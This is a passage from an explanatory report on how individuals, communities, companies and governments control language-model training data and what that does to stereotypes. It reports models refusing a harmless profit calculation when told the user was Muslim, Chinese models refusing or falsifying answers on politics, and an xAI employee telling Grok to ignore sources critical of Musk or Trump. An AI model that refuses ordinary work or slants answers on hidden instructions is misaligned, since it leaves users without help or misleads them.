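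Nearly all the Czech and Slovak defaults came from Shoptet, a platform for online shops. Without its template, the share of sites opting out would fall from 3.82% to 0.84% in the Czech Republic and from 2.94% to 0.88% in Slovakia. The next table shows how much a switch's default setting matters.

| Company | Setting unless the owner changes it | Share of its sites that opt out |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell (Polish shops) | Opted out | 95% |
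| Shoptet (Czech, Slovak and Hungarian shops) | Opted out | 60% to 67% |
| Cloudflare | Not opted out | 0.3% to 2.1% |
| Squarespace | Not opted out | 0.2% |

Such a large gap is hard to explain without the defaults, although owners who choose Cloudflare may differ from those who choose Shoptet. Shoptet introduced its default only in August or September 2026, so many shop owners may not have noticed it yet, and some may agree with it. Lawenda did not survey them. The law is unsettled on whether a platform's default counts as the rights holder's decision.

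The figure of three quarters also overstates the role of defaults across the Slovak web. Lawenda took his lists of sites from Common Crawl, which rarely records a site that blocks its crawler. In a random sample from the official Slovak register, 4.30% of reachable sites opted out, and company defaults accounted for only 30% of the opt-outs. Another 47% of the opt-outs came from sites whose file matched no other site's, though software had probably generated many of these files too.

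In all five countries, popular sites opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as others. Large publishers and platforms use this form of control more than individuals do. People who write on a forum or a social network can't edit its robots.txt file, and someone else may have copied their text to a site that allows crawlers.

### Account settings and data rights

People who don't run a website have to rely on the settings of the services they use. In 2025, ChatGPT's consumer accounts allowed training on conversations by default. Users could switch this off under "data controls", but the change applied only to new conversations. That autumn, Anthropic asked Claude's users whether it could train on their conversations, using a form with permission already switched on. If users accepted, Anthropic would keep their conversations for up to five years instead of 30 days.

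Such terms change often, and they can cover content outside the service. Sasson's site, Technical SEO News, reports that Meta's terms from 30 October 2026 allow it to train on the website of any business that uses its products.

Conversations may influence a model more per word than web pages do, because companies can use them in post-training, where a slight preference among raters can become a strong one in the model. If people who dislike stereotyped answers opt out more often than others, the remaining conversations will contain fewer objections to such answers. Companies don't publish who opts out, so outsiders can't check whether this happens.

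People in the EU can also object under the GDPR when a company relies on "legitimate interests" to train on their personal data. They write to the company and explain how their situation justifies the objection. The company must stop unless it can show compelling reasons that override the person's interests, and it normally has one month to reply. If the objection succeeds, the person can also have the data erased. Someone who gets no satisfactory answer can complain to the national data protection authority. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed an unconditional right to object to AI training, without having to give reasons.

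The right to object doesn't require companies to ask first. In May 2025, a German court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on the public Facebook and Instagram posts of adults, who could object or make their posts private. An objection also covers only the person's own data, so a woman engineer has no right to have a stranger's joke about women engineers in general removed.

### What withdrawal does to a group's share

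Suppose a group writes a share s of a corpus and withdraws a fraction g of its text, while everyone else withdraws a fraction o. Its new share is

new share = s(1 − g) / [s(1 − g) + (1 − s)(1 − o)]

The table applies this to a group that writes 10% of the corpus.

| Withdrawn by the group | Withdrawn by everyone else | Group's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 40% | 10% | 6.9% |
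| 10% | 40% | 14.3% |

If every group withdraws the same proportion of its text, each group's share of the training data stays the same, so there is no reason to expect fewer stereotypes. There would still be less text in total, which could be a problem for a dialect that was already rare.

Unequal withdrawal also changes who describes the group. In an invented example, members and outsiders each write 50 passages about the group, and 20% of the members' passages and 50% of the outsiders' contain a stereotype, which is 35% overall. If members withdraw 40% of their passages and outsiders withdraw 10%, 30 passages by members and 45 by outsiders remain, and the stereotyped share rises to 38%. If the rates are reversed, it falls to 32%. The direction depends on who withdraws more, and in this example even a large imbalance changes the share by only three percentage points.

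One person's decision to leave the training data has almost no effect, because someone who has published a million words has written about 0.00005% of a corpus the size of OLMo 7B's. An individual therefore can't noticeably harm their group's representation by leaving, but the group's share falls if enough members leave.

The closest real-world test concerns politics. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the robots.txt files of 3,668 news outlets in 2025. They found that 58.0% of the politically neutral outlets blocked GPTBot, compared with 19.6% of the left-leaning ones and 4.1% of the right-leaning ones. Among outlets with a record of accurate reporting, 55.4% blocked it, compared with 3.7% of those with a poor record. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), by Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, found that among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable news sites disallowed at least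 one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites.

Training data also became more partisan over this period. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti classified about 15,000 websites by whether Democrats or Republicans shared their links on Twitter. Among sites with a balanced audience, 18.5% disallowed GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, compared with about 7% of sites with a strongly partisan audience. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of text from strongly partisan sites in FineWeb, a widely used corpus built from Common Crawl, rose from 27.7% to 31.0%.

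The formula gives a rough idea of whether blocking could explain this. If partisan sites started with 27.7% of the text and withdrew 7% of their own, while all other sites withdrew 18.5% of theirs, the partisan share would rise to 30.4%, so blocking seems large enough to explain most of the change. But this calculation assumes that all sites are the same size, and it uses block rates for GPTBot, although FineWeb depends on CCBot. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti make no causal claim, and partisan sites may simply have published more.

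More partisan text could strengthen some stereotypes. On strongly right-leaning sites, "immigrant" appeared with "illegal" unusually often, and on left-leaning ones with "detention". The researchers did not train a model, so it is unknown whether a shift of about three points would change a model's output. They also classified sites by political audience, which gives little indication of whether women or ethnic minorities withdraw more of their writing than others. Blocking does not necessarily make a corpus worse in every way. The share of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards.

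A direct test would be to train one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the pages whose owners have opted out, then compare the models' stereotypes. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open model, carried out part of this test. It applied current robots.txt blocks to pages collected in earlier years and removed the pages that were now off limits. English lost more text than other languages. On the Czech and Slovak web, online shops are the largest group of opt-outs, and their product descriptions probably contain few stereotypes about people.

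### Why unlearning suits records better than stereotypes

Opt-outs mostly affect future models. To remove data from a finished one, a developer can retrain it without that data, which is reliable but very expensive. Most unlearning methods instead adjust the existing model. A common approach continues training to reduce

error on text to keep − λ × error on text to forget

where λ sets how strongly the method pushes towards forgetting. The minus sign rewards the model for getting worse at predicting the unwanted text, while the other term protects the rest of its abilities.

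This suits a leaked phone number or a false claim about a named person, because someone can point to the text and a tester can ask the model for it afterwards. Even then, the removal is often shallow. In *TOFU* (2024), Maini and colleagues taught models facts about 200 invented authors and then tried to remove some of them. None of the methods they tested came close to matching a model that had never seen those facts. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang and colleagues studied methods that also try to preserve a model's other abilities, and found that the models retained 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge on average. That figure rose to 83% when they compressed the models by storing their numbers less precisely, a routine way to save memory.

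A company may block a model from outputting personal information instead of trying to make the model unlearn it. The privacy organisation noyb complained in 2024 that ChatGPT gave a wrong birth date for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block information about the person but couldn't correct the date. Blocking the output can protect someone's privacy reasonably well, but the information stays in the model.

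Stereotypes are harder to remove because no single document contains them. Suppose a corpus has 5 million sentences that refer to a nurse as "she" and 1 million that use "he", so 83.3% use "she". If one nurse has 100 sentences about herself removed, that share falls by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. Lowering it to 75% would require removing 2 million sentences, most of them accurate and harmless. The model would also lose whatever else it learned about nursing from those sentences. Yahia and colleagues found that a model's stereotypes tend to follow how often words occur together across the whole corpus, so removing a few documents should have little effect.

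Developers can instead target the biased association directly. *Can Machine Unlearning Reduce Social Bias in Language Models?* (Dige et al., 2024) tested a method that fine-tunes a copy of a model on biased text, measures how its weights change and subtracts that change from the original. This lowered bias scores in open models. But the method doesn't remove anyone's data, an individual's erasure request would not trigger it, and only someone with access to the model's weights can use it.

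Synthetic data makes removal even harder. If a company deletes a writer's work after a model has learned from it, that model's output may already be in the training data of later models. Hutiri and colleagues point out that nobody can then trace the material back to the original writer.

### The case for control on other grounds

Individual control is still worthwhile, because its best justifications don't depend on whether it reduces stereotypes. The simplest is consent. A person who wrote about their divorce for a support forum may object to a company building a product from it, even if the product works just as well without their post. They shouldn't have to show that withdrawing the post would improve the model, because the company wants to use the text and should have to justify doing so.

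A single document can matter a great deal for privacy, because a model that reveals one patient's diagnosis has harmed that patient regardless of the rest of its training data. Individuals control too little of that data to do much about stereotypes, but withholding even one document can help prevent a privacy harm.

Refusal can also give people something to bargain with, because it is hard to sell access that is already free. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that some newspapers, including *Le Monde* and the *Wall Street Journal*, blocked most AI crawlers but admitted OpenAI's. They attribute this exception to licensing agreements.

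Commentators disagree about how much bargaining power this creates. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that the Advocate General's reasoning assumes publishers can bargain, which no competition authority has found. The Decoder's *Google lets sites opt out of AI search results* argues that opt-outs won't weaken Google because most sites have no alternative. To make refusal less damaging, Britain's competition authority requires Google to let publishers withhold content from AI search features and from training, and forbids it to penalise those who do, as Search Engine Journal reports. An individual who isn't a publisher usually has even less bargaining power, unless many people pool their data rights.

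Hutiri and colleagues object to opt-outs from training because they make a creator accept every future use of a model or refuse them all, and put the work of refusing on the creator. They propose that companies assume refusal unless a creator opts in, and check the creator's conditions each time someone uses the model. For example, a singer could allow fans to imitate her style for private use but forbid it in advertisements. Software would check the purpose of each request against her terms before producing a song in her style.

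This would give artists control over style and likeness, which copyright protects poorly. All five authors work at Sony AI, part of a group that owns a large music catalogue and would benefit from such a system. The proposal requires an identifiable person whose permission the software can check. A request for a song in the style of a named singer involves such a person, but nobody can give or refuse permission for the association between nurses and women. Finer-grained consent could stop a model from using one woman's voice for a caricature and still leave its general portrayal of women unchanged.

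### Controlling one's own assistant

People have much more influence over the assistant they use themselves. Many chatbots store facts about the user and let the user write instructions that apply to every conversation. Both features add text to the model's input, so the model itself stays unchanged. Fine-tuning goes further and adjusts the model's internal numbers based on the user's writing or ratings.

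Suppose an assistant moves a fraction v of the way from its usual answer to what the owner already believes, and the owner then moves a fraction w of the way towards that answer. The owner's belief shifts as if they had read the ordinary answer but given it a weight of only

w × (1 − v)

In an occupation where women hold half the posts, the owner might guess 20%, and an ordinary assistant might estimate 35%. If w is one third, reading that estimate would move the owner's guess to 25%. An assistant with v at 0.6 would estimate 26% instead, which would move the owner's guess to 22%. The owner would still see a better estimate than their own, but their guess would improve by only 2 percentage points instead of 5.

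The same adjustment can protect an owner whose estimate is more accurate than the model's. Someone who correctly believed the figure was 50% would lower their estimate to 45% after reading the ordinary answer, but only to 48% after reading the personalised one. Personalisation therefore keeps people closer to their existing beliefs, whether those are right or wrong.

The size of v probably depends on what the owner tells the assistant. In tests by Adas and colleagues, stating a belief hardly changed the models' answers, but asking for reasons on one side often changed the verdict. If this carries over, a memory that the owner distrusts a political party should change the answers less than a standing instruction to support their views. The instruction would also apply to conversations that the owner no longer connects with it. But those tests used single prompts, and months of stored conversations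 may have a stronger effect.

Memories can also trigger the model's own preconceptions about the user. In *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models*, Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2024) told nine models that the user belonged to one of 31 groups, such as Muslims, atheists or teenagers. They then measured how accurately the models answered test questions and how often they refused unsafe requests.

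Both measures varied with the identity. In one example, a model that had been told the user was Muslim refused to calculate the profit on a renovated house, saying the question promoted illegal activity. GPT-3.5 answered general knowledge and mathematics questions less accurately for most identities than when it had no information about the user. Some identity information was useful. For example, models often became more careful when told the user was a minor. These models are now old, so the size of the effect may have changed. Still, someone who only wants help with mathematics has little to gain from storing their religion in an assistant's memory.

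Fine-tuning on personal ratings probably carries the greatest risk of entrenching a belief, because preference training can magnify a slight leaning. Other people's ratings may offset one person's leaning in a shared model, but a personal model has only its owner's ratings. If the owner keeps training the model on whichever of its answers they like best, the leaning could grow with each round.

An owner can also use these controls to reduce stereotypes. An instruction to avoid stereotypical portrayals helped in tests by Le Jeune and colleagues. Anyone can add such an instruction to their assistant in a minute, and it affects their own results far more than withdrawing their writing from a corpus would. The people who most need it may be unlikely to add it, because they don't see their beliefs as stereotypes.

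A standing request to challenge the owner's views has a similar flaw to a request for support. Models often give whichever verdict the prompt calls for, so the assistant might argue its owner out of a correct belief. Asking for the best evidence on both sides before any verdict avoids telling the model which answer to reach, although Adas and colleagues did not test that instruction.

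## Control by communities, companies and governments

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) points out that a developer can ignore one person who threatens to withhold data. An organisation that controlled the data of millions of people would be harder to ignore. It could refuse access, charge for it or attach conditions, such as testing the model for stereotypes before release.

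### Trusts and cooperatives

Chan and colleagues propose a national data trust, in which a board of trustees would manage training data on the public's behalf. The trust would copy text from the web, obtain users' data from technology companies and gather the human ratings that developers use in preference training. It would license the collection to commercial developers for a share of their revenue, and this money could support artists and others whose work the models use. The trustees would decide what to leave out, supervised by a panel that includes marginalised communities.

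The main obstacle is that developers can copy the web themselves. Chan and colleagues consider a ban on scraping infeasible, so they rely on incentives and technical checks that a participating developer has used only the trust's data. In one check, the trust would plant secret pairs of inputs and responses in the data and later test whether the model had learned them. In another, it would rerun parts of the training to see whether its data produced the same changes in the model. Neither check is dependable yet. The trust would also lose bargaining power if synthetic text replaced human writing.

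This proposal comes without an experiment, so any effect on stereotypes is a guess. Control over the ratings might matter more than control over web text, since preference training can magnify raters' slight leanings. A trust could correct such a leaning by choosing raters carefully, but it could also introduce one.

A data cooperative would let people vote on how the data they supply is used. It could withhold only its members' data, so its influence on a stereotype would depend on how much of the relevant text those members had written. A cooperative of nurses would control very few of the millions of sentences about nurses. Speakers of a small language are in a stronger position, because they may hold most of the good material that a developer could use.

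### A Māori speech collection

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, holds such a collection. According to ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, the broadcaster's app gathered more than 300 hours of recordings in ten days, on top of 3,500 hours of audio from native speakers. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* reports that contributors keep ownership of their data and that the broadcaster's licence forbids using its tools for discrimination or surveillance. The licence is named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, which the journal article *Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika* discusses in the context of a history of outsiders using Indigenous knowledge without consent or payment.

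The measured benefit is in speech recognition. *Future-proofing te reo with data science* (Cleary, 2024) cites a Time magazine report that the broadcaster's software transcribes Māori with 92% accuracy, better than similar attempts by large technology companies. So a community can keep control of its data and still build a better tool than outsiders. But accurate transcription is not evidence of fewer stereotypes, and an English-language model would still learn about Māori people mostly from what others have written.

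### Data that owners can take back

FlexOlmo, an experimental language model from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, lets people contribute data without handing it over. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, started with a model that they had trained on public web text. Each data owner takes a copy, adds a module called an expert and trains only that expert on their own data, leaving the public part unchanged. The developer then joins the experts into one model. For each token, a component called a router scores the experts, picks the few with the highest scores and combines their outputs:

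output = Σ (weight of expert i × output of expert i)

where the router's scores determine the weights. Removing an expert removes its term from the sum, and with it whatever the expert learned from its owner's data. Nobody has to retrain the model.

The researchers tested the design with seven collections that stood in for private data, including news, Reddit posts and academic papers. The combined model averaged 52.4 on a range of tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. When they removed the news expert, the model wrote worse news stories but did about as well as before on unrelated tasks.

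Data owners decide whether to contribute, and whoever runs the model can choose which experts to switch on. Shi and colleagues suggest that an operator might use an expert trained on toxic text for detecting abuse but switch it off for conversations with the public. This could ease the trade-off that filtering creates between reducing toxicity and preserving capability.

An owner who withdraws still can't recall copies of the model that other people have downloaded, or remove the same passages from the public text. An expert may also reveal some of the data it was trained on. When given the openings of documents from the mathematics collection, the combined model closely reproduced the continuation of 0.7% of them, compared with 0.1% for a model that wasn't trained on the collection.

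Shi and colleagues did not test for stereotypes, but their design would make such a test unusually easy. A researcher could have the model write stories about engineers with the Reddit expert on and then off, and count the women in each set. Switching off experts would not remove any stereotypes the model learned from the public web text.

### Coordinated changes by users

People can also influence a model by agreeing to change the data they produce, which researchers call algorithmic collective action. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) traces the idea to earlier work on coordinated edits and on data strikes, in which users withhold data.

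Adding text can take much less effort than withholding it. In the earlier nurse example, lowering the share of "she" from 83% to 75% meant removing 2 million sentences, but adding about 670,000 sentences about male nurses would have the same effect. A rival group would then have to add about 3.3 million sentences about female nurses to restore the old share, so in this example the group writing against the majority needs far fewer sentences.

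Even 670,000 sentences is a lot of work, and many people would leave it to others because they would benefit from a fairer model whether or not they helped. Campaigns can also interfere with each other. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) considers groups that unknowingly target the same system and may help or hinder one another. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) derives bounds on each group's success that depend on the groups' sizes and how well their goals align. The bounds held for classifiers trained on edited synthetic and US census data, but these classifiers are far simpler than language models.

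### Text that governments write

Governments already produce text on the scale such a campaign would need. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the open training corpus CulturaX for material that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found long passages that overlapped with this material in 1.64% of the Chinese documents, and in up to 24% of those that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would keep most of the matching documents.

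To test how such text affects a model, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen little Chinese, on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news articles scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or random web pages. They then applied standard post-training in English. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where no change would give 50%. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but to a lesser degree. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it answered that China is a democracy.

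This is good evidence that scripted text changes answers, and changes them more than ordinary news about the same events does. It doesn't show amplification, because the 80% figure measures how often answers became more favourable, not by how much. Articles concentrated at the end of pretraining may also have more influence than the same articles scattered through a corpus.

Waight and colleagues compared commercial models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Research assistants judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answers about China more favourable 75% of the time, but found no such difference on other subjects. The team also studied 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its language. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its language favoured its government compared with the answers in English. These comparisons are correlations, and some of the difference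 may come from opinions ordinary people hold and post. They also concern attitudes to governments, so they are only indirect evidence about stereotypes of women or ethnic groups.

Waight and colleagues expect this kind of influence to be strongest when an institution produces a lot of text, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language that is rare in training data and mostly confined to one country. Both communities and states can meet these conditions. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports that state media supply 6.8% of web pages in Māori and 17.8% of those in Uyghur. Of these state media pages, all the Māori ones come from editorially independent broadcasters, while 58.5% of the Uyghur ones come from government-controlled outlets.

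Opt-outs have shifted the mix of state media in English web crawls toward government-controlled outlets. Their share of state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The last jump came after mid-2024, when the number of pages from independent broadcasters fell several-fold, which Li and colleagues attribute to publishers blocking crawlers. The 93% figure overstates the change, because state media of both kinds fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages. Controlled outlets therefore rose only from about 0.14% of all pages to 0.18%, while independent ones fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%. Li and colleagues also applied 2025 labels to every year, and those labels count the US government's international broadcasters as controlled. With 2022 labels, the controlled share of state-media pages rises from 33% to 82%.

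State media can also reach users through articles a model looks up, even if the model wasn't trained on them. When the researchers let models look up articles while answering questions about territorial disputes, a country's state media shifted the answers towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest for articles in English, which governments write for foreign readers.

### China's rules on training data

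China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bans content that harms the nation's image or incites people to overturn the socialist system. It also requires measures against discrimination by sex, ethnicity, faith, age and other characteristics, including when providers select training data. Article 7 requires them to make that data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. The Measures do not specify what a provider should do when an accurate source harms the nation's image.

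The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect in November 2025, sets more precise rules. Providers must sample each source before collecting from it, and may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After collection, they must sample again and then filter all the remaining data with methods such as keywords, classifiers and manual checks. They must combine any foreign data "reasonably" with domestic data. The standard also protects individuals in some ways. Providers may not collect pages whose robots.txt file forbids it, and they need people's consent to use their personal information.

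The 5% rule can remove far more than the offending text. If 6% of a newspaper's articles break the rules, the provider cannot use the other 94% either. Google's word list similarly removed whole pages from C4 because of a single word. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, translated a draft of a related standard on training data and says its safety rules extended to content that criticises Communist Party rule. CSET also says it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the 2025 standard.

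Chinese models answer political questions differently from other models. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025, asking each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, and the other five less than 3%. Some answers were false. For example, one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist.

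Censored training text can't explain the whole gap. If it did, each model should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between languages was smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. The gap also shrank on less sensitive topics. Pan and Xu think companies deliberately restrict answers to comply with the rules, though they caution that their comparison doesn't prove the cause. A government can therefore shape a model both through its training text and through the restrictions companies add later.

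### American rules on "woke AI"

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless users ask for them or can readily see them. The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers in pictures. It covers only government purchases and advises against regulating what private customers can buy.

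The order's definition of DEI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", which might cover a developer's decision to put more women engineers in a model's stories. The definition also includes the concept of unconscious bias, yet it condemns discrimination by race or sex. A developer who reduces a model's implicit bias against women applicants could reasonably wonder whether the government would see this as removing discrimination or adding ideology.

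The White House budget office, OMB, turned the order into purchasing rules that December. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats the neutrality principle but drops the words "such as DEI". Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies. They must ask vendors for an acceptable-use policy, a document summarising the model, system or data, guidance for users and a way to report outputs that break the principles. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, the model's standing instructions and any changes the developer made to satisfy foreign governments. The memo does not require vendors to hand over a training corpus. It expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

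These rules depend heavily on what vendors disclose about themselves. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticises the memo for allowing self-evaluation and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies, has drafted a standard contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The March draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that a model followed the principles. The June draft removed that qualification, so contractors would have to ensure it, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. Comments were due by 3 August, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

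Unlike the Chinese rules, the American order applies only to developers that sell to the federal government. But maintaining a separate version for one customer costs money, so some developers may apply the government's preferences to the model that everyone uses.

### A plan to rewrite the corpus

The owner of an AI company doesn't need a law to change its training data. On 21 June 2025, Elon Musk announced in a post that his company xAI would have its Grok model rewrite the whole body of human knowledge, filling gaps and removing mistakes, and would then train Grok again on the result. VOI's *Elon Musk Announces Plans To Use Grok 3.5 To Re-investigate Human Knowledge* (2025) reproduces the post, in which Musk complained of "far too much garbage" in models trained on uncorrected data. Business Today's *Too much garbage* (2025) reports that Musk also invited users to submit "divisive facts"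 for training, meaning statements that are politically incorrect but, in his view, true.

There is a fair case for correcting a corpus, since web text contains many errors and developers already filter it and have models rewrite parts of it. Musk's proposal differs in its scale and in who judges what is an error. Musk did not explain in his post how Grok would recognise errors, and a model that learned a falsehood from the web may treat a true statement as the mistake. A similar problem may explain why Llama's polite rewrites of toxic sentences did so little to reduce bias. Rewriting the corpus would also make Grok's skew harder to trace unless xAI kept the original for comparison.

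The post only stated an intention, so it does not show what later versions of Grok were trained on. There is firmer evidence of interference through instructions. The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge* reports that in February 2025 an xAI employee told Grok to ignore sources that described Musk or Trump as spreading misinformation. xAI confirmed the change but called it unauthorised. Such an instruction takes minutes to add or remove, while a change to the pretraining corpus requires retraining and is much harder for outsiders to detect.

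### Which skew counts as an error

The Chinese government, the American government and Musk all describe their aim as making models more accurate or objective. They disagree partly about facts and partly about what a model without bias would do. Pan and Xu note that "bias" can mean different things to researchers, including an unbalanced picture of reality, a distortion of facts or the enforcement of an ideology. On gender and occupation, people mainly argue that a model should reflect the world as it is, treat genders equally or present a range of views.

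The best argument for making a model's output match the world is that people act on what it tells them. A student who wants to know how many mechanics are women needs the real figure, even if it is discouraging. Anyone can check that figure against official statistics without trusting the developer's values. The pictures of the Founding Fathers could likewise be checked against the historical record, and they were plainly wrong.

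But "accurate" can mean different things when a model has to fill in a detail the user left out. Suppose 90% of the workers in some job are men. A model that always guesses "he" will be right about 90% of individual workers, but all its characters will be men. A model that randomly writes "he" 90% of the time will match the workforce, but its guesses will be right only 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. As with the blurred photographs of cooking, the most accurate guess for each person exaggerates the skew, so a developer has to choose between the two kinds of accuracy.

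Supporters of equal treatment argue that today's workforce partly reflects past exclusion, and that a model would carry this exclusion forward if it used the current shares to make decisions. An applicant is also not responsible for her group's average. Suppose 80 men and 20 women apply for ten posts in that job. Half of each group are qualified, all equally well, and the employer hires only qualified people.

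| Target | Women hired | Chance for a qualified woman | Chance for a qualified man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the current workforce | 1 | 10% | 22.5% |
| Ignore gender | 2 | 20% | 20% |
| Hire equal numbers | 5 | 50% | 12.5% |

Only the rule that ignores gender gives equally qualified people the same chance. Matching the workforce puts women at a disadvantage, and requiring equal numbers does the same to men. So equal treatment and equal numbers are different ideals, although people often call both "fair".

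Equal numbers of men and women in an occupation are easier to defend in fiction, where no one's job is at stake. Pictures of workers can shift what people believe about an occupation, as the experiment on age showed, so stories that mirror today's workforce may help preserve its gender imbalance. But a reader who sees as many female mechanics as male ones may conclude that women no longer face barriers in the trade.

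Those who favour many views point out that people disagree about why so few mechanics are women and whether anyone should try to change it. Statistics can't settle the second question, and it would be odd for one company to settle it for users in dozens of countries. Developers may also take a side without noticing. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* found that models from different regions and languages assess political figures differently.

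When a model offers a range of views, someone still has to choose them and decide how much space each one gets. If the developer allots space by the amount of published text, governments and other prolific publishers gain influence. If the developer uses opinion polls, it has to choose which country's polls to use. A program that screens job applicants can't offer a range of views, because it has to recommend someone.

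The three targets conflict less when the task is clear. A model should give the real figure when asked how many mechanics are women, ignore gender in a hiring decision, and present the main arguments on each side when asked about quotas. Stories are the hardest case. A teacher who asks for ten stories about mechanics might want one woman, to match the trade, or five, to encourage the girls in the class. The developer could publish the default and let the teacher choose, which would also fit the American order's exception for judgements that users request or can readily see. Developers can't set a different target for each task by rebalancing the pretraining corpus, because the same text shapes the statistics, the hiring advice and the stories.
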